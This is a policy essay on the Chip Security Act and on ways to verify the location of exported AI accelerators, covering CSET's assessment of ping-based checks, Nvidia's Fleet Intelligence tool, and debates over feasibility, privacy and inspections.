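The most thorough public assessment of these methods is CSET's *Tracking AI Chips* (September 2026), by Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen. They judged each method on verifiability, accuracy, security and repeatability, and found timed replies (which CSET calls "ping-based location verification") and physical inspections the most feasible. CSET considers timed replies more robust than other ways of locating a device, inventory software, and inspections by video or mail.

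Video did poorly because a camera in the Thai warehouse would have shown rows of boxes with the right labels.

CSET prefers a central ping system, with inspectors to follow up its leads. Pings cost less than visits in the long run, and the savings grow as more chips go into use. A missed ping could mean a broken network card or a chip being smuggled to Shenzhen, and an inspector can find out which by visiting the site. An inspector who asked to see the machine would also catch an owner who had copied the chip's key and sold the chip. The IAEA likewise combines its measures so that one covers what another misses.

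CSET judges the cost of location checks "feasible but non-trivial". It expects the checks to produce leads and make smuggling more expensive. It also warns of significant shortcomings that limit their effectiveness and net value, and thinks these have had too little attention. The dependence on a secret key and the 20-mile accuracy are presumably among them. CSET does not urge Congress to require location checks, and its advice applies only if policymakers decide to go ahead.

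In that case, CSET would start by letting each company responsible for chips use the check it prefers. After a testing period, BIS could mandate whatever worked best or leave the choice open. The June amendment would allow this approach. But companies would then decide how strictly to police their own sales, and one with doubtful customers has a reason to choose a lenient check.

CSET is stricter about who keeps track, recommending that one body know where each chip is supposed to be and check that it is there, even after the chip has changed hands several times. That body could be BIS, the chip designers or a trusted third party. Without such a body, a chip can disappear between two companies' records without anyone having to report it. IAPS also recommended a central register. The June amendment would let Commerce record each chip's location and current user and demand the necessary information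 from anyone in the supply chain, but would not require it to do either.

CSET also wants a BIS-certified third party to run the servers, so that the results don't come from companies whose sales depend on them.

### Nvidia's fleet software

The only system of this kind now in wide use is Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence, an optional tool introduced in 2025. Nvidia officially presented it as a way for large cloud companies to manage their accelerators, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia develops software-based tracking for AI GPUs to quash smuggling concerns*. The free, open-source tool shows customers where their GPUs are, monitors their health and uses cryptography to check their integrity (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*).

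In November 2026, Nvidia moved towards requiring some cloud providers to use Fleet Intelligence, its monitoring tool. Cloud providers in Southeast Asia would reportedly have to join a monitoring programme to qualify as official partners (Tom's Hardware, *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*). Then, on November 30, Nvidia announced that it would require Fleet Intelligence for all "neoclouds" (companies whose main business is renting out GPUs) outside the United States. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’* that the records feed into BIS audits and that the tool already covers more than 100,000 data center GPUs. Nvidia gave no start date for the requirement, according to Voltgrid News.

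A hundred thousand is a modest number, equal to 2.5 percent of the four million H100s that Baker and colleagues assumed when estimating the cost of replacing existing chips. The requirement also applies only to neoclouds, so it would not cover a foreign telecoms company or government that buys accelerators for itself, or a shell company that had no intention of running them.

Still, the tool might have helped in a case like the Thai one. The replicas had no working GPUs, so if each of the 2,107 servers in the warehouse was supposed to hold eight accelerators, about 17,000 GPUs would have been missing from the map. Somebody would have had to explain month after month why such expensive machines were never switched on. This only works if someone at Nvidia compares the map with the list of sales and is willing to follow up on the difference.

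CSET's concern about conflicts of interest applies here, because Nvidia earns money on the sales that the tool might show to be illegal. However, the company is under heavy pressure from Congress, and regular BIS audits would make it hard to overlook a large gap.

Customers have an incentive to cooperate as long as they want more chips. Richard Rudometkin, a vice president at International Computer Concepts, a server company with an office in Malaysia, told Martin that the company would adopt the tool if it helped customers get approval. A buyer who plans to disappear after one large order has no such incentive.

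### Is it feasible?

The Semiconductor Industry Association, the American chip makers' trade group, has called the bill's mandates potentially infeasible. Foster says Nvidia privately told him otherwise. MIT Technology Review reported his account in November 2026, and Newsroom America summarised it as Nvidia saying the tracking requirements were technically doable.

Foster is one of the bill's main sponsors, so his account of a private conversation is not neutral evidence, but Nvidia's conduct since then supports it. Nvidia can verify the location of 100,000 GPUs and plans to make this compulsory for a whole class of customers, so it can't easily maintain that verifying location is impossible. Avellar's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, also for IAPS, describes a range of checks that could be in place within about a year, the same period that the bill gives Commerce.

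The two sides may partly be talking about different cases. Locating chips is feasible now if the customer cooperates, but if the owner has money, laboratory equipment and a strong wish to hide them, it depends on how well the key is protected, and the industry's objection is reasonable there. The amendment avoids the second case by requiring only techniques that are "feasible and appropriate" on the day the bill becomes law. This makes it hard to call the mandate infeasible, but the first generation of checks will be no better than what is already available.

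*Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage*, a 2025 essay in Tech Policy Press, argued that tracking chips in real time could not work at scale. That objection has held up poorly, but the essay's other argument, that a chip's location does not show who is using it, has held up better. A GPU in Singapore might be serving an American company or training models for an intermediary with ties to China. The Chip Security Act does not address this problem, but the Commerce Department's new rules on remote access do, and so would part of the AI Overwatch Act.

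Supporters mostly make a more modest claim, that the checks would help a small agency decide where to investigate. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* describes them as a way to spot suspicious activity so that officials can use their limited resources better. Checks that can sometimes be beaten would still serve that purpose if they were wrong less often than forged declarations, which is a low standard.

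### Trust abroad, privacy and inspections

CSIS asks whether such controls would preserve global trust in American technology. Nvidia made a similar argument against kill switches in August 2025, writing that there is no such thing as a "good" secret backdoor (Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia Opposes Potential Kill Switch Feature in Exported Chips* (2025)). The bill's location checks would not be secret and could not switch anything off. But in the H20 dispute, American lawmakers' calls for tracking were enough for the Chinese regulator to raise the matter, and buyers elsewhere may share its concern.

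The ping reveals little private information, only that a certain key is within a certain distance of the server. The register is more sensitive because it would show the US government who uses each chip, and so roughly how much computing power every foreign customer has and where. Some countries restrict the transfer of such data abroad. The June amendment directs Commerce to clarify how the rules would apply in those countries and to be flexible where local law requires it.

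Foreign buyers might get easier access to chips in return for accepting the checks. One argument for the checks in the original U.S. House of Representatives text was that better detection would allow larger and faster shipments to partner countries. The June amendment has a weaker provision, under which Commerce would recommend where it could relax export rules for chips with checks. An honest buyer in Malaysia, who has needed a licence for advanced chips since November, might value that more than the privacy lost to the checks.

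Other critics think the bill is too weak. In the blog post *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026), who admits to having no legal background, makes two complaints about the committee's March text. The first is that inspections are only optional, and "periodic" rather than random. The Thai case supports random inspections, since the group there allegedly used the day before the inspection to prepare. The second is that the deadlines are longer than those in the 2025 version and too long for a technology that moves as fast as AI.

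The first complaint is valid, but Commerce could address it by requiring surprise visits in its final rule, since the word "periodic" doesn't rule them out. The second is harder to judge. Commerce could act before the deadlines, and a rushed rule might lock in a poor method for years. But the alleged diversion of $510 million worth of servers in the Super Micro case took only a few weeks, so waiting a year could allow many more diversions.

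Surprise visits can also check for a chip only at the address where it is supposed to be. Once a chip has reached China, American inspectors can't follow it, and it will still run normally. But a visit can reveal which buyer lost the chip and roughly when, in time to refuse that buyer's next order.
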